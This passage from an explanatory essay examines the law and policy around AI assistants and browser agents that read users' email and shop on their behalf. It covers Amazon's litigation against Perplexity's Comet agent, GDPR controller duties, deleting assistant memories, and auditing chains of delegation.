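The rules also make it harder to compete with Google. Its own assistant, Gemini, can read Gmail without a third party's token, while a start-up has to pay for an assessment before it can offer the same service to many users. The assessment is still reasonable, because a small company with a million mailboxes and poor security would be a serious danger. But Google sets this requirement for companies that compete with its own assistant, and a regulator could require the same assessment without that conflict of interest.

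### Amazon against Perplexity

Slack and Google can impose terms on connectors because connectors have to request data from them. Browser agents don't have to. Before Perplexity released its browser agent, Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to identify the agent with a user-agent string, a line of text that would have let Amazon recognise and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking law that LinkedIn had used against hiQ, and California's equivalent law.

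On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney barred the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site, as PPC Land reported in *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026). According to FindLaw, she reasoned that Perplexity had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An earlier ruling supported her reasoning. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Facebook could shut out Power Ventures even though users had willingly shared their passwords with the company, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains.

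The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on 4 August. The judges called the agent "a tool, not a person" and concluded that the customer is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, with the agent's help. On the evidence before them, Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent instructions but never contacted Amazon's servers directly. The judges also worried about exposing ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for using an agent (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

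The ruling covers only what counts as access under the two hacking laws, and a footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

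Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court on 21 September, the latest known step in the case. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and that Amazon is now relying on contract law. If Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers did contact Amazon's, the August ruling will lose much of its factual basis.

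The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's new assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see people's passwords and that anything they share goes into secure storage.

Some of what Amazon wants could benefit its customers. A screenshot of someone's orders may show her medicines and her home address, and the August ruling puts no limit on what Perplexity may do with it. But Amazon also earns money from advertisements that an agent's user may never see. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity told the appeals court Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads. Amazon denied that advertising was its main concern and said the agent would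 make shopping worse. One of its complaints about Muse, that agents bypass its personalised pages, is more about how Amazon sells things than about privacy. The judges thought an injunction would "impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

For now, the hacking law may favour agents over connectors, even though agents are more intrusive. A connector contacts the platform from its maker's servers, so the Power Ventures decision may still let the platform block it. An agent like Comet's, which runs on the customer's computer, can see more and is harder for the platform to control, yet the August ruling protects it. If Slack or Google makes its API too restrictive, companies will have a reason to switch to agents that use screenshots.

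### Who is responsible for the correspondents' data

The EU's GDPR does not apply to what Dana does with her own mail for purely personal reasons, but it does apply to the companies that process the mail for her. It distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which acts on a controller's instructions and has fewer duties. If Dana ran a shop and connected its mailbox to the assistant, the shop would normally be the controller and the assistant's maker its processor. If the maker also used the messages to improve its own products, it would become a controller for that use.

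When Dana connects her private mailbox, the assistant's maker is probably a controller from the start. The to-do company may also be a controller, for the data it receives. Responsibility is hard to assign because the model selects what to send to which tool during the task. If it sends her entire correspondence with the builder when the app needed three lines, the maker, the model provider and the to-do company can each blame the others, and courts have hardly begun to decide such cases.

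The builder also has the right to ask the maker what data it holds about him, but he could do so only if he knew that Dana used its assistant. A controller that gets someone's data from another person must normally inform the person the data is about, unless this would take disproportionate effort. A company with millions of connected mailboxes would surely rely on that exception.

The United States has no general federal privacy law to settle these roles. The FTC can pursue companies for breaking promises like the one Harpa made in the Chrome store. HIPAA and FERPA, the federal laws on medical and educational privacy, mainly bind hospitals, insurers, schools and their contractors, not a company that a patient or student has chosen. Vekaria and colleagues thought that collecting health records and grades violated these laws, but that is doubtful. The FTC's 2020 order also does little here,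 since it exempts transfers that users start themselves through a portability protocol, and an assistant's maker might argue that its connector is one.

### Purposes, memory and logs

The GDPR requires companies to collect data for specified purposes, which is hard to apply to a general-purpose assistant. Its maker could give the purpose as "carrying out your instructions", which covers almost anything. The rule would restrict the assistant more if a regulator applied it to each instruction, much as UK open banking already limits licensed companies to the service a customer has requested. Dana's question about her builder would then justify a search for his messages, but not for her doctor's. But if Dana asks the assistant to tell her whenever something important arrives, that instruction gives it a reason to read everything every day.

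Disconnecting the assistant stops new requests to Gmail but may not delete the data it has already retrieved. The nine messages may still be in the chat history and in server logs, and the to-do app still has its list. Many assistants also have a memory, which keeps facts from one conversation for use in later ones and might now include the fact that Dana is having her kitchen rebuilt. In the audit by Vekaria and colleagues, four assistants sent earlier chats to their makers' servers, and two stored the full history in the user's browser, where it could remain after the session ended.

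The GDPR's right to erasure can cover all of these copies, and some American states also have deletion rights, but someone has to find the copies first. The note about the kitchen may no longer show that it came from an email, so a maker that deleted everything labelled as Gmail data could easily miss it. The simplest remedy is to record the source of each memory when the assistant creates it, so that disconnecting the mailbox can also delete the memories that came from it.

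### Who can check

No single company has a full record of what happened to the builder's messages. Google can see that the assistant requested nine of them, but not that the model passed part of them to a to-do app. If one assistant hands a task to another, which then calls a tool, the tool's access token identifies only the last step. *AIP* (2026) describes this problem and proposes a protocol to record the chain of delegation.

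The maker's logs could fill much of this gap, and 90.8% of the apps that Majeed and Mahmoud studied had some form of logging. But a log with the full text of every message creates another copy to protect and delete. An auditor could learn most of what matters from a log that recorded only which messages the assistant opened, which instruction led it to open them, and where it sent the results.

Platforms have given themselves some power to inspect connectors. Slack (2022), for example, reserved the right to audit apps and demand proof that they followed its terms. European data protection authorities can go further and demand access to a connector maker's records and premises. Neither power helps much with a browser agent that nobody can recognise. Amazon's most defensible request is that agents identify themselves, though this would also let Amazon block them.

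A law could require agents to identify themselves and forbid platforms to reject them without good reason, much as UK banks must accept any licensed company their customer chooses. The EU's Digital Markets Act does part of this by requiring the largest platforms to give users, and third parties the users authorise, free and continuous access to the users' data. This right of access is different from a right to have an agent make purchases. The Act covers Amazon's marketplace, but in 2023 the European Commission decided not to apply it to Gmail.
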